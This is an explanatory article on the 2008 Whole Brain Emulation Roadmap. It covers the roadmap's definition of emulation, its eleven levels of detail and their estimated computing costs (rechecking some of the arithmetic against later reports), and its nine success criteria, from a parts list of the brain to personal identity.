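# Emulation levels and success criteria in the 2008 Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap

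## What did the 2008 roadmap mean by emulating a brain?

Whole brain emulation (WBE) is the proposed one-to-one modelling of a particular brain's function in software, using data from that brain. Science fiction usually calls it "uploading". Researchers would scan a brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a software model and run it on a fast enough computer. A faithful model would behave in essentially the same way as the original brain. No one has yet emulated a human brain.

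In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom tried to work out what emulating a brain would take. Both worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University research centre, which published the study as a technical report. The report grew out of a workshop that the institute held in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007 for specialists in computational neuroscience (the mathematical and software modelling of nervous systems), brain scanning, computing, nanotechnology and neurobiology. It combines a white paper circulated before the workshop with the participants' additions. The workshop set aside ethics, personal identity and theory of mind, on the view that those discussions would benefit from a better understanding of the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom called the report a first draft. According to Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, a group now aims to publish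 a heavily revised edition.

The 2008 Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap argued for studying emulation partly because a working one would be an ideal test bed for experiments on the brain. It also argued that copyable brains might cause economic upheaval so large that even a small chance of it deserved study.

### A design that experiments could refute

Sandberg and Bostrom admitted that it is easy to hand-wave about a technology that exists only on paper. They took their remedy from *Falsifiable design* (2007), an essay by the computer scientist Nick Szabo. Szabo started from patent law, which requires inventors to describe an invention well enough for another engineer to build it. Designs for far-off technologies always fail that test, so he proposed a weaker one. The designer may admit to not knowing how to build the device, but must explain how it would work if built, where the main uncertainties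 lie and which experiments would reduce them. Success in those experiments would lead towards a working device, and failure would show that the design probably cannot work. Szabo exempted only the most predictable fields, such as computer science and simple physics, where calculation is a good enough guide, and he counted biology among the unpredictable ones.

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that for WBE, the demand meant a sketch of how an emulator would work, a roadmap of the technologies it needs, a list of the main uncertainties and proposals for experiments. Explicit levels of detail and success criteria let such experiments test a falsifiable claim, that a given level of detail is enough to produce a given result.

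Sandberg and Bostrom also wanted a way to measure how far away success was. They thought WBE had a well-defined goal, whereas artificial intelligence lacked "any clear metric" of that distance. They expected an emulation to need chemical information that no wiring diagram contains. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum therefore reads the remark too narrowly in *Everything and More* (2022) when he takes the metric to be how close researchers have come to replicating a brain's complete wiring diagram. His worry still applies, though, because if wiring is not enough, the distance to the goal stays unclear until someone establishes what else a model must copy.

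### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator is a program that makes one computer behave like another. It tracks what the original machine would hold in its processor and memory, and updates those contents by the same operations the original would perform. It does not model the currents in the original's circuits, because that would be slow and would add little that a user cares about.

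Sandberg and Bostrom use "emulation" for a model that reproduces a system's outward results by mimicking its internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description, and "simulation" for one that mimics only the results. They also describe an emulation as a one-to-one model with all the relevant properties of the original, while a simulation has only some of them.

The definition depends on what counts as "relevant", which the roadmap calls a crucial issue. This can vary with the emulation's purpose and even within one machine. An emulator can have the faster computer it runs on do a mathematical calculation directly, without reproducing the original machine's steps, but it may need a detailed model of the electronics to reproduce an analogue video effect. Engineers built computers with a clean boundary between electric currents and logic operations. Whether brains have a comparable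 boundary, which the roadmap calls scale separation, is an open empirical question.

*State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still uses the distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on one person's diary. Such a model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it.

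Using a real brain's wiring does not by itself make a model an emulation either. In September 2026, several online demonstrations used the newly released wiring map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, and one appeared to show a fly playing the video game *Beat Saber*. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined them in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose source he could find lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The *Beat Saber* model was overtrained on a single track and made little use of what the fly was supposed to see.

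### The strict definition, and why it gave way

Sandberg and Bostrom put a formal version in a footnote. Let x(t) be the complete state of the original system at time t, and I its input. One rule, f, moves the state forward by a step, and another, g, turns the state into an output O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

The model has a state X of its own, with its own rules F and G:

X(t+1) = F(I, X(t)),  O(t) = G(X(t))

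The model starts within a small error ε₂ of the original's state and receives the same inputs. It simulates the original if it produces the same outputs within a tolerance. (The footnote's formula, |x(t) − X(t)| < ε₁, is a little stricter than its wording because it limits the difference between the states.) The simulation is also an emulation if F = f, meaning that both systems change by the same rule. States may be relabelled as long as each state of one system matches exactly one state of the other. For example, a model that stores voltages in millivolts has the same dynamics as one that stores them in volts. The condition excludes a model that works differently inside and produces lifelike output only because of how G was chosen.

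A simulation of a chaotic system cannot meet this definition for long, because tiny differences in the starting state grow rapidly. If an error doubles every ten milliseconds, a discrepancy of one part in a billion becomes as large as the quantity itself after thirty doublings, or three tenths of a second. Even a model with F = f would soon exceed the tolerance. Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that a system of just three neurons can become chaotic, so the brain very plausibly contains chaotic dynamics, in which case nobody could simulate it in the strict sense.

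Brains are also noisy, yet meaningful brain states still follow one another, which suggested a softer standard. If a model's errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, its behaviour is "practically indistinguishable from a possible evolution of the original system". An emulation may therefore diverge from the original, as long as it stays within the range expected of the original under the same noise or chaos. This standard also answers the common objection that digital computers cannot copy an analogue brain. Each extra bit of precision improves the ratio of signal to rounding error by about six decibels, so enough bits can reduce rounding error below the background noise in recordings of brain tissue, which is on the order of tens of microvolts.

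Sandberg and Bostrom said only that such a definition may be possible and did not give one. The softer standard is also harder to check. Testers can't just compare a recording of the model with a recording of the brain, because the two may differ even when the emulation meets the standard. They have to decide which features of the behaviour count, then compare ranges of behaviour.

Emulating a brain on a computer requires brain activity to be computable. Sandberg and Bostrom relied on the physical Church–Turing thesis, the conjecture that a Turing machine (an idealised general-purpose computer) can compute any function that a physical system can. If brain activity is such a function, some program can reproduce it, though they acknowledged that this doesn't guarantee that any practical computer could run the program.

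*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, a philosophy paper about computer chips that imitate neurons, makes a different distinction. A simulation only needs to share a mathematical structure with its target, while a duplicate must also have the same relevant measurable properties and work through the same relevant physical processes. By these definitions, an ordinary digital computer running a perfect F = f model of a brain would still be a simulation, because it has no cell membranes with voltages across them. Sandberg and Bostrom would call it an emulation. The disagreement matters most to people who think consciousness depends on the brain's physical causal powers and cannot be produced by computation alone.

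### Brain, mind and person

Three terms in the report keep that dispute apart from the engineering. A brain emulator is software, possibly with dedicated hardware, that models the states and functional dynamics of a brain in fairly fine detail. A mind emulation is a brain emulator detailed and correct enough to produce "the phenomenological effects of a mind", which is to say experience. A person emulation is a mind emulation of one particular mind. (The report's table of criteria also uses "person emulation" for something else, the ability to fill a social role.)

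By these definitions, every person emulation is a mind emulation and every mind emulation is a brain emulator, but the definitions do not guarantee the reverse. In a paper largely about that gap, Mandelbaum argues that whether copying a brain's connections would also copy its experiences depends on which theory of consciousness is true, even if the mind is entirely physical.

### Parts and rules in place of full understanding

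Nobody understands how the brain produces thought, but Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesised that WBE could be achieved without that understanding. An emulation would require a database of all the necessary low-level information about a brain, together with local update rules, which fix how each part changes from one moment to the next. One can know how a piece of brain tissue is organised and how it responds to signals without knowing why it is organised that way.

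The roadmap's example is rhythmic firing. Suppose the brain ties separate features into a single concept by making groups of neurons fire in step. If that rhythm arises from the properties of the neurons and their network, a correct and complete model of those properties will produce it, even if the programmers have never heard of the theory. Sandberg (2013) repeated the idea in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, writing that WBE would copy biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it".

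Sandberg and Bostrom stated that whole brain emulation is impossible without some functional understanding of the brain. Researchers need theories to tell which data matter, and they need some grasp of higher-level phenomena to know whether a model is working. Sandberg and Bostrom expected success to come with a broad understanding of many low-level processes, but far less than a full account of the mind. The hypothesis therefore relies on explaining the brain's parts rather than thought itself, and it is limited by how well researchers understand those parts.

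### What the parts are

A neuron receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends them out along another fibre called the axon. The human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, which signal to one another at junctions called synapses. Long-term memory depends on changes in the strength of these synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that a model with fixed synapses would probably be a severely confused mind, unable to form lasting new memories.

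Axons carry signals as spikes, which are brief pulses of voltage across the cell's outer membrane. Spikes depend on ion channels, pores in the membrane that let electrically charged atoms through and can open in about a tenth of a millisecond. Neuroscientists had long debated whether neurons convey information mainly by how often they spike or also by exactly when. Some synapses grow stronger or weaker depending on the order in which two neurons fire, with a precision finer than five milliseconds, so Sandberg and Bostrom thought it prudent to assume that an emulation must reproduce the timing of spikes.

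At most synapses, a spike triggers the release of a neurotransmitter, a chemical that carries the signal to the next cell. Neuromodulators are substances that alter how neurons signal, and they affect mood, learning, perception and consciousness. In 2008, about 10 major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators were known, and more discoveries were likely. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it was probably crucial to model all the modulatory interactions, which requires measuring their effects as well as listing them.

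Proteins, the large molecules that cells build from genetic instructions, form the receptors that detect neurotransmitters, the ion channels and much of the machinery that adjusts synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that up to about 35,000 types of protein might be directly involved in signalling between and within neurons.

A connectome is a map of the connections in a nervous system, between regions or between individual neurons. Microscopes are better at supplying this part of the database than any other, but the map leaves a good deal out. For example, many synapses are "silent" because they lack a receptor they need to respond, and they look the same as working synapses under an electron microscope. A complete map could therefore show a connection that currently does nothing.

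The report's first scale covers how much of all this a model must include. It has eleven levels of detail, from whole functional modules down to quantum interactions. The second scale measures achievement with nine success criteria, from an inventory of parts to the survival of a person. A model's position on one scale does not determine its position on the other. A team might model every neuron of a mouse brain down to its membrane currents, fill the gaps with averages from hundreds of mice, and get a model that behaves like a mouse but not like any particular mouse. Another team might get the same result from a much coarser model if the finer detail turned out not to matter.

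## What are the eleven levels of detail, and what would each one cost?

Sandberg and Bostrom adapted their eleven emulation levels from a hierarchy of brain models that John Fiala introduced at the 2007 workshop. Level 1 has the least biological detail and level 11 the most. From level 4 onwards, each level keeps everything in the previous one and adds to it.

### From modules to molecules

Level 1, the computational module, directly represents information and the steps for processing it, without neurons, as in "classic" artificial intelligence, where programmers write out symbols and rules. Sandberg and Bostrom guessed that a brain might need 100 to 1,000 such modules.

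Level 2, brain region connectivity, divides the brain into about 100,000 regions, treats each as a functional module, and links them according to a connectome shared by the whole species.

Level 3, the analog network population model, simulates about 100 million groups of neurons within the regions. It represents each group's activity as an average over time, such as 20 spikes a second, without recording when each spike occurs. Many artificial neural networks work similarly.

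Level 4, the spiking neural network, represents individual neurons and each of their spikes. It adds each neuron's firing properties and the changing state of its synapses. In a typical "integrate-and-fire" model, a neuron sums its inputs and, when the total crosses a threshold, fires and resets.

Level 5, electrophysiology, adds the cell membrane, with its ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages. It uses compartment models, which divide each neuron into small pieces and calculate the voltage and currents in each. Many of these models use Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 equations, which treat the membrane as an electrical circuit and the ion channels as variable resistors.

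Levels 6 and 7 add chemistry. Level 6, the metabolome, tracks the concentrations of neurotransmitters and of metabolites, the small molecules that cells make and consume. Level 7, the proteome, adds protein concentrations and gene activity. Gene activity has to change for a neuron to alter its connections in the long term. Models at these levels calculate reaction rates from concentrations and ignore individual molecules, much as ordinary chemical simulations do.

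Level 8, states of protein complexes, adds how proteins combine into larger working assemblies. Level 9, distribution of complexes, adds the locations of those assemblies and the internal geometry of the cell. Location matters because a receptor on the surface of a synapse can detect a neurotransmitter, but the same receptor stored inside the cell can't.

Level 10 (stochastic behaviour of single molecules) is a mechanical model of the entire brain that tracks the position and random motion of every molecule. Level 11 adds quantum interactions within and between molecules. Most workshop participants expected an emulation to need a level of detail between 4 and 6.

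### Understanding against computing power

Deeper levels need more computing power but less understanding, because physicists know the basic mechanics of molecules well, whereas nobody knows everything that a brain region computes. A level 1 model could run on a small computer, but building it would require something close to a complete theory of the mind. Modellers wouldn't need that theory at level 10, but they would need the positions and types of about 10²⁵ molecules. With depth, the data also change from a small amount of very complex information, such as the content of mental processes, to an enormous amount of simple information.

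The trade is probably least attractive at levels 7 to 9, which need far more computing power than level 5 and also require biochemical rules that researchers have only partly worked out. For example, about 200 kinds of molecule take part in changing the strength of synapses, and Sandberg and Bostrom did not know whether an emulation would have to model the whole network or only a few core functions it carries out.

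Level 11 may be fundamentally infeasible to compute. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that even if it isn't, quantum limits on scanning might be the main obstacle.

### How fine the steps and images must be

A simulation usually advances in small time steps, and halving the step doubles the computation. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that capturing the timing of spikes required a resolution finer than 0.4 to 1.4 milliseconds. They assumed steps of 1 millisecond at level 4, toward the coarse end of that range. Level 5 uses steps of 0.1 milliseconds, about the time an ion channel takes to open. The steps shrink to a millionth of a second at level 9 and a millionth of a billionth of a second at level 10.

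Imaging has a similar constraint. The thinnest axons, and the necks of the tiny spines on which many synapses sit, can be 50 nanometres wide or less. Tracing them requires several pixels across their width, so the roadmap calls for imaging on the 5-nanometre scale. Workshop participants settled on dividing the brain into blocks of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. A 1.4-litre human brain contains about 10²¹ of these blocks, so storing one byte for each would take a billion terabytes. That is more than 100,000 times the memory of a level 4 model, because most of the image data are used only to work out where each neuron goes.

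### The price list

To estimate memory, Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied the number of entities in a model by the bytes needed for each. To estimate processing, they multiplied the number of entities by the calculations per step for each and the steps per second to get FLOPS (floating-point operations per second). They then extended past trends in hardware prices. Memory per dollar had been growing tenfold every 4.8 years, and processing per dollar tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers or every 6.4 years for commodity (mass-market) computers.

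The table combines the Roadmap's results for a human brain running at normal speed. Each year listed is the earliest in which $1 million would supposedly buy the hardware. A state variable is any quantity the model has to keep updating, such as a voltage.

| Level | Entities | Memory (terabytes) | Steps per second | FLOPS | Year for memory | Year for processing (supercomputer / commodity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
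| 1 | 100–1,000 modules | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| 2 | 10⁵ regions, 10⁷ connections | 0.00003 | ? | ? | 2008 | ? |
| 3 | 10⁸ populations, 10¹³ connections | 50 | 10² | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2008 / 2023 |
| 4 | 10¹¹ neurons, 10¹⁵ connections | 8,000 | 10³ | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2019 / 2042 |
| 5 | 10¹⁵ compartments, 10¹⁶ state variables | 10,000 | 10⁴ | 10²² | 2019 | 2033 / 2068 |
| 6 | 10¹⁸ concentrations | 10⁶ | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ | 2029 | 2044 / 2087 |
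| 7 | 10¹⁹ concentrations | 10⁷ | 10⁴ | 10²⁶ | 2034 | 2048 / 2093 |
| 8 | 10²⁰ protein states | 10⁸ | 10⁴ | 10²⁷ | 2038 | 2052 / 2100 |
| 9 | 10²¹ states and locations | 10⁹ | 10⁶ | 10³⁰ | 2043 | 2063 / 2119 |
| 10 | 10²⁵ molecules | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ | 2069 | 2111 / 2201 |
| 11 | about 10²⁶ atoms, or fewer molecules | ? | 10¹³–10²⁰ | ? | ? | ? |

Sandberg and Bostrom called these order-of-magnitude estimates "quite debatable". They argued that exact numbers were unnecessary because a tenfold error would move a predicted date by only about five years.

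### Checking levels 4 and 5 by hand

A level 4 model has 10¹⁵ connections, each stored in eight bytes. Four bytes record where the connection leads, and four hold its current state. The total is 8 × 10¹⁵ bytes, which is the 8,000 terabytes in the table. Four bytes can distinguish only about 4.3 billion destinations, too few for 100 billion neurons. A fifth byte would raise the total to 9,000 terabytes and hardly affect the forecast.

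The processing figure for level 4 contains a larger slip. The roadmap assumes 10 operations per connection per step and 1,000 steps a second:

10¹⁵ × 10 × 10³ = 10¹⁹ FLOPS

The roadmap lists 10¹⁸, which is ten times too low. Correcting it moves the supercomputer date back 3.7 years, from 2019 to about 2023, and the commodity date back 6.4 years, from 2042 to about 2048. Using steps of 0.1 milliseconds would add another factor of ten and delay each date by the same amount again.

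The memory estimate for level 5 depends on the number of compartments. An imposed voltage fades along a nerve fibre as V(x) = V₀ exp(−x/λ), where x is the distance and λ, the length constant, is typically 2 to 5 millimetres. Modellers commonly make each compartment a tenth to a twentieth of λ long, and the voltage falls by about 5% over a twentieth. Densely branched fibres need much shorter compartments, about 10 micrometres or less. Sandberg and Bostrom used the number of synapses as a rough guide to the number of compartments, assuming 10,000 for each of 10¹¹ neurons, or 10¹⁵ in all. With ten one-byte state variables per compartment, the emulation would need 10,000 terabytes of memory.

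The units in the processing row are unclear. It lists 10³ "FLOPS per ms per compartment", alongside 10⁴ steps a second. If each compartment needs 1,000 operations per millisecond, the total is 10¹⁵ × 10³ × 10³ = 10²¹ FLOPS. The listed total of 10²² requires 1,000 operations per step, and there are ten steps in a millisecond. The lower total fits the roadmap's source better. In that source, a comparison of neuron models, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich gave figures of 1,200 operations per millisecond for the Hodgkin–Huxley equations and 5 for the simplest integrate-and-fire model.

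An appendix to the roadmap gives a third figure for almost the same model, 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS, but this omits the factor of 1,000 needed to convert milliseconds to seconds. The same row lists the memory as 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits, although multiplying its own factors (10¹⁵ compartments at 14 bytes each) gives 1.12 × 10¹⁷ bits. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) repeats the mistaken memory figure as the top of the roadmap's storage range.

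### How the forecasts have fared

The supercomputer dates have the wrong price attached. They start from Roadrunner, a machine that passed 10¹⁵ FLOPS in May 2008 and cost about $100 million, yet the column heading promises the same performance for $1 million. An appendix gives a formula that does take Roadrunner's price into account:

FLOPS per dollar = 10.26 million × 10^((year − 2008)/3.7)

By this formula, $1 million bought about 10¹³ FLOPS in 2008. Level 4 as listed needs 100,000 times more, or five tenfold increases, which would take about 18.5 years. This moves level 4 from 2019 to 2026 and level 5 from 2033 to 2041.

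The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* puts the cost of a typical leading supercomputer at $600 million and lists El Capitan, a 2024 machine, at 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS and 5,400 terabytes of memory. Together, these figures suggest that $1 million now buys about 2.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOPS and 9 terabytes. Level 4 as listed would need roughly 350 times as much processing and 900 times as much memory.

The roadmap's slower forecast, for commodity computers, has held up much better than its faster one, for supercomputers. Without adjusting for inflation, the commodity formula predicts that $1 million would buy 1.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOPS in 2024 and 2.3 × 10¹⁵ in 2026, close to what El Capitan provides per $1 million. The supercomputer formula predicts about 75 times too much for 2024. The memory forecast also looks far too optimistic, since El Capitan's entire memory is smaller than the 8,000 terabytes that $1 million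 was meant to buy by 2019. That comparison is a little unfair, because supercomputers use fast memory that costs more than ordinary memory.

For level 4, 2042 is a better estimate than 2019, and 2048, which corrects the arithmetic, is better still. Machines built for artificial intelligence could bring the date forward. xAI's Colossus cluster, with 100,000 chips, could in theory exceed 10²⁰ FLOPS, ten times the corrected demand. It reaches that speed with 16-bit numbers, which are much less precise than the 64-bit numbers used to rank supercomputers, so the gain depends on whether a brain model can tolerate the rounding.

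### A mouse-sized comparison

A mouse has about 0.1% as many synapses as a human, so the roadmap's human figures can be divided by 1,000 to estimate a mouse emulation. Level 4 would need 8 terabytes and 10¹⁵ FLOPS, or 10¹⁶ FLOPS with the correction. At El Capitan's price per FLOPS, $1 million would buy enough computing power for the uncorrected figure. The commodity forecast had put that much computing power within a $1 million budget by 2023. Level 5 would need 10 terabytes and 10¹⁹ FLOPS, or 10¹⁸ FLOPS if the operation count is per millisecond.

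The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that emulating a mouse brain needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory and only about 0.1 petaFLOP/s (10¹⁴ FLOPS). The memory figures are within a factor of ten of the roadmap's. The processing figure is 10,000 to 100,000 times smaller than the roadmap's for level 5, mainly because it assumes one or five compartments per neuron instead of 10,000. The processing needed for each compartment is similar. The newer estimate allows up to 4 million operations per second for a neuron. If that figure is for the five-compartment version, each compartment needs 800 operations per millisecond, compared with 1,000 in the roadmap.

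*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a later online summary by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, raised the mouse figure to between 5 and 10 petaFLOP/s and left the memory figure unchanged. The roadmap's listed level 5 figure is then 1,000 to 2,000 times higher, still close to the 2,000-fold difference in compartments. At the roadmap's rates of progress, a 2,000-fold improvement takes 12 to 21 years, so how finely a neuron is divided matters much more than the errors in the table. For a human brain, the summary gives about 10¹⁹ FLOPS, the same as the corrected level 4 figure, and 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes of memory.

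These newer numbers are low partly because the models leave out neuromodulation and long-term changes in synapses.

### Moving the data

Sandberg and Bostrom expected raw computing power to be one of the main limits on large simulations. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the main hardware bottlenecks are now memory and interconnects, the links that carry data between chips. Peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while the speed of reading and writing memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of interconnects 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, those rates compound to about 59,000-fold, 110-fold and 29-fold.

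A single Blackwell Ultra, a recent Nvidia chip, can calculate fast enough to run the mouse model, which needs 0.1 petaFLOP/s. But the chip has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so the model would have to be spread over four to seven chips that constantly exchange signals. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), estimates that a simple mouse model needs about 20 graphics processors and a human one about 20,000, and expects the human model's processors to spend most of their time moving data. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) compares the computing power needed for a human emulation to that of an entire data centre.

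The roadmap anticipated part of this, warning that storage capacity was growing faster than access speed, which might force emulations to run on many small processors, each with its own memory.

The level 4 estimate is based on updating every synapse a thousand times a second, even when no spike arrives. An event-driven program needs less computation because it updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. If neurons fire once a second on average, this cuts synaptic updates by a factor of 1,000. The reduction in computation is smaller when neurons fire often, because the program has to keep track of a huge number of events. It is also smaller for Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, because their voltages change continuously between spikes.

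### Running a model the size of a human brain

Several teams have already run models with as many neurons as a human brain, mainly to test whether computers could handle that scale. In 2005, Izhikevich simulated 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses on 27 processors, taking 50 days to simulate one second of brain activity. He saved memory by regenerating the connections as needed instead of storing them, which works for random wiring but not for the recorded wiring of a particular brain.

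In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. According to Schons, the model ran at 1/120th of normal speed, so about five minutes of biological time took roughly ten hours to compute. Most of the delay came from processors waiting for signals from one another. The team cut the synapses to an average of 600 per neuron, five to ten times fewer than in a real brain, and estimated the wiring from an MRI scan about a million times too coarse to show single cells. Faster interconnects would speed up such a model but would not supply the missing wiring. The summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* names experimental data, ahead of hardware and algorithms, as the main barrier to better models.

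## What would count as success, from a parts list to the same person?

The eleven levels describe what a model contains. Sandberg and Bostrom also drew up nine success criteria for what it should achieve, each with a condition and the properties that matter most for meeting it. They described few tests, so only the observations for criteria 1b, 3, 5 and 6a in the table below follow the roadmap, and the others are illustrations.

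| Criterion | Condition | Property it requires | Observation that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, parts list | An inventory of all objects at one size scale, with their properties and interactions | Structure, chemistry and dynamics accurate at that scale | Fresh tissue contains no kind of object that the list lacks |
| 1b, complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain | Enough resolution and information to infer function from structure | Software recovers the true wiring and function of a sample that researchers already understand |
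| 2, brain database | The scan and parts list combined into a map of one brain's low-level objects | One software object for each object in the scan | Any synapse in the images has exactly one entry, and every entry has a synapse |
| 3, functional brain emulation | A substantial range of the basic brain activity typical of the species | Generically correct cause and effect at small scales | The model shows slow-wave sleep and waking states |
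| 4, species generic brain emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species | Long-term change, appropriate responses, full learning capacity | A mouse model learns whatever normal mice can learn |
| 5, individual brain emulation | Activity characteristic of one particular brain, and closer to that brain's than to any other's | Correct responses, with most memories and skills intact | An animal learns a response before scanning, and its emulation still has it |
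| 6a, social role-fit emulation | Fills a social role, such as a job, and other people accept it there | Depends on the role | People who know the person cannot tell the emulation's answers from the person's |
| 6b, mind emulation | Experience of the same kind as the original brain would have produced | Consciousness like a normal human being's | No agreed test |
| 6c, personal identity emulation | A continuation of the original mind, as the same person or as a surviving continuer | The original person has reason to care about the emulation's future as their own | No agreed test |

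### Milestones before anything runs

Criteria 1a, 1b and 2 are not emulations because none of them involves running a model of the brain. Under the roadmap's formal definition, the parts list (1a) supplies most of the update rule, the scan (1b) supplies much of the starting state, and the database (2) combines the two. An emulation also requires a computer to apply the rule to the state.

Sandberg and Bostrom thought the milestones were valuable in themselves. They expected a complete parts list to help brain research as genomics had helped cell biology. There, though, the "parts list" includes the location of every synapse, which the table puts under the scan. The table's division is more useful because one inventory of types could serve every brain in a species, while each brain needs its own scan.

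A sharp, complete scan can still leave out function, as it does with silent synapses. The roadmap proposed two kinds of check. In the first, researchers would grow an artificial network with a program called NETMORPH, cut it into virtual slices and measure how well reconstruction software recovers the original. In the second, they would image real tissue whose function they already know and try to work out that function from the images alone. Software that traces every fibre correctly in the first check could still fail the second.

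The nine criteria leave out emulations of part of a brain, such as a retina or a small cluster of insect neurons rebuilt from scanned tissue. These partial emulations do run, and they would show that the method works before anyone attempts a whole brain.

### From any mouse to one mouse

Criterion 3 sets a fairly low bar. In slow-wave sleep, large groups of neurons fire and fall silent together about once a second, but simple artificial networks can also produce rhythms, so a rhythm alone is weak evidence of a successful emulation. The criterion therefore requires the activity to come from simulating the objects in a brain database and to cover a "substantial range", which the roadmap doesn't quantify.

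Criterion 4 adds learning, which makes it much harder to meet and to check. Testers would have to run the model for a long time and give it a body to control. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped for a simulated body good enough to fool a real animal connected to it.

The name "species generic" is a little misleading. Elsewhere, the roadmap says that a simulated organism built from general data about its species is not a true emulation, because it is not based on any individual. Criterion 4 therefore seems to describe a model built from one brain's data that is recognisable as a normal member of the species, but not as the particular animal that was scanned.

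For criterion 5, the roadmap suggests training a snail or an insect before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation keeps the trained response. A single response could mislead, because the animal might have behaved that way without training. In a safer design, an experimenter would toss a coin for each of ten flies to decide whether to train it to approach or avoid a smell. Someone who does not know the results of the tosses would then sort the emulations by how they respond to the smell. Someone guessing would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of sorting all ten correctly. Even if all ten were correct, keeping one trained response is much less than keeping most of an animal's memories and skills.

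A poor copy could also meet the condition for criterion 5 without having the corresponding property, because the condition only requires it to resemble its original slightly more than it resembles anyone else. The property, keeping most memories and skills, is far more demanding, and "most" has to be quantified.

Linssen and Koene (2025), both of the Carboncopies foundation, explain in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* why the number is hard to set. Reconstructions of a fruit fly larva's brain miss some synapses. If synapses store memories, these gaps could erase or distort them, much as retrograde amnesia destroys memories formed before an injury. More computing time improves the reconstruction, but with diminishing returns. Linssen and Koene propose measuring fidelity with tests of the network's activity and of the emulated individual's skills.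 The results could be compared with those of the original individual, as in criterion 5, or of a typical brain, as in criterion 4. They acknowledge that a single overall score is difficult to define because people will disagree about which losses matter.

### Work, experience and survival

Sandberg and Bostrom mainly examined criteria 1 to 5. They considered 6a, 6b and 6c poorly understood and hard to turn into measurements, but included them for completeness because of the philosophical interest in emulation.

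Criterion 6a is the most testable of the three, but it mixes facts about the emulation with facts about society. An emulation might do everything an accountant does and still fail because no employer will accept it. The standard also varies with the role. The strictest version the roadmap proposes is a personalised Turing test. In the usual Turing test, a judge exchanges written messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In the personalised version, the judges know the person who was emulated and try to tell that person's responses from the emulation's.

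According to Sandberg and Bostrom, no criterion up to and including 6a appears to need strong metaphysical assumptions. That seems right, because those criteria all concern activity and behaviour that other people can observe. They still depend on large scientific assumptions, such as that the brain's activity is computable and that researchers can understand its components well enough to model them.

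Criterion 6b requires the metaphysical assumption of multiple realizability, the view that physically different systems can have the same mental state. For example, pain is multiply realizable if an octopus and a human can both feel it despite their very different nervous systems. For an emulation to meet the criterion, computers must also be able to have the same mental states as brains. The criterion doesn't strictly require physicalism, the view that everything depends on the physical, because experience might instead arise by a further law of nature wherever the right organisation exists.

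Koene, who took part in the 2007 workshop, offered some biological evidence in a 2014 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. After some injuries, a different part of the brain takes over a lost function, and normal mental life resumes. Koene acknowledged that this does not happen for every function. The evidence also covers only functions that move from one piece of living tissue to another, so it supports a weaker claim than 6b needs.

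Criterion 6c is met if it would be rational for a person to have prudential self-concern for their emulation. Prudential self-concern is the special interest people take in their own future, which makes them save for retirement or dread next week's operation. Two people could agree on every fact about the emulation and still disagree about whether this concern would be rational.

### Does meeting one criterion mean meeting the others?

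The roadmap calls the criteria a hierarchy. The order is strict up to criterion 3, because the database needs the scan and the parts list, and the running model needs the database. After that, a model might meet a later criterion without meeting an earlier one. A model with an adult's memories but fixed synapses might resemble that adult more than it resembles anyone else, yet fail criterion 4 because it could not form lasting new memories. A generic emulation that trained as an accountant might meet 6a without meeting 5. If experience needs only the right kind of waking activity, a model that meets only criterion 3 might have some experience.

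Sandberg and Bostrom said it was not obvious how 6a, 6b and 6c relate to one another, or how far criteria 4 and 5 entail them. An emulation that fully met criterion 5 should at least have the skills to do the original person's job, though other people might not accept it. Whether it would also have experiences depends on whether multiple realizability is true.

Sandberg and Bostrom argued that meeting criterion 3 at fine enough resolution would imply some or all of the others, given "some supervenience thesis". One set of properties supervenes on another if two things can't differ in the first without also differing in the second. If mental properties supervene on physical ones, two physically identical brains must have identical experiences. An exact material copy of a brain would therefore appear to meet every criterion, except possibly 6c. They thought that a simulation of every particle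 would plausibly suffice too, even if consciousness depends on quantum effects.

If the mental supervenes on the physical, an exact physical copy of a brain has the same experiences as the original. This does not extend to a computer that simulates the brain's particles, because the computer is physically very different from a brain. We can conclude that the simulation has the same experiences only if we also assume that experience depends on a pattern of cause and effect that the brain and the computer share. That assumption relies on multiple realizability, the idea that different physical systems can have the same mental states. Behaviour does not require this assumption, because a simulation that gets every particle right also gets the signals to the muscles right.

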